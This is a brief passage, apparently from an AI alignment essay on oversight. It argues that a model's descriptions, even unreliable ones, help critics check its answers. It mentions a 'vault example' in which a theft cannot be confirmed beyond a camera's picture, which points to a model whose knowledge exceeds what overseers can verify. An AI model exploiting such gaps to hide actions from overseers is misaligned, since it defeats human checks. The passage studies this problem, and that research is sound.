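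The descriptions do not need to be that reliable to help a critic. If one mentions a particular step, a person or another model can check that step in the answer. An invented detail wastes only the time spent checking it, and a correct one becomes an ordinary critique. In the vault example, people can check only against the camera's picture, so a description of the theft would still be as hard to confirm as what the model says.
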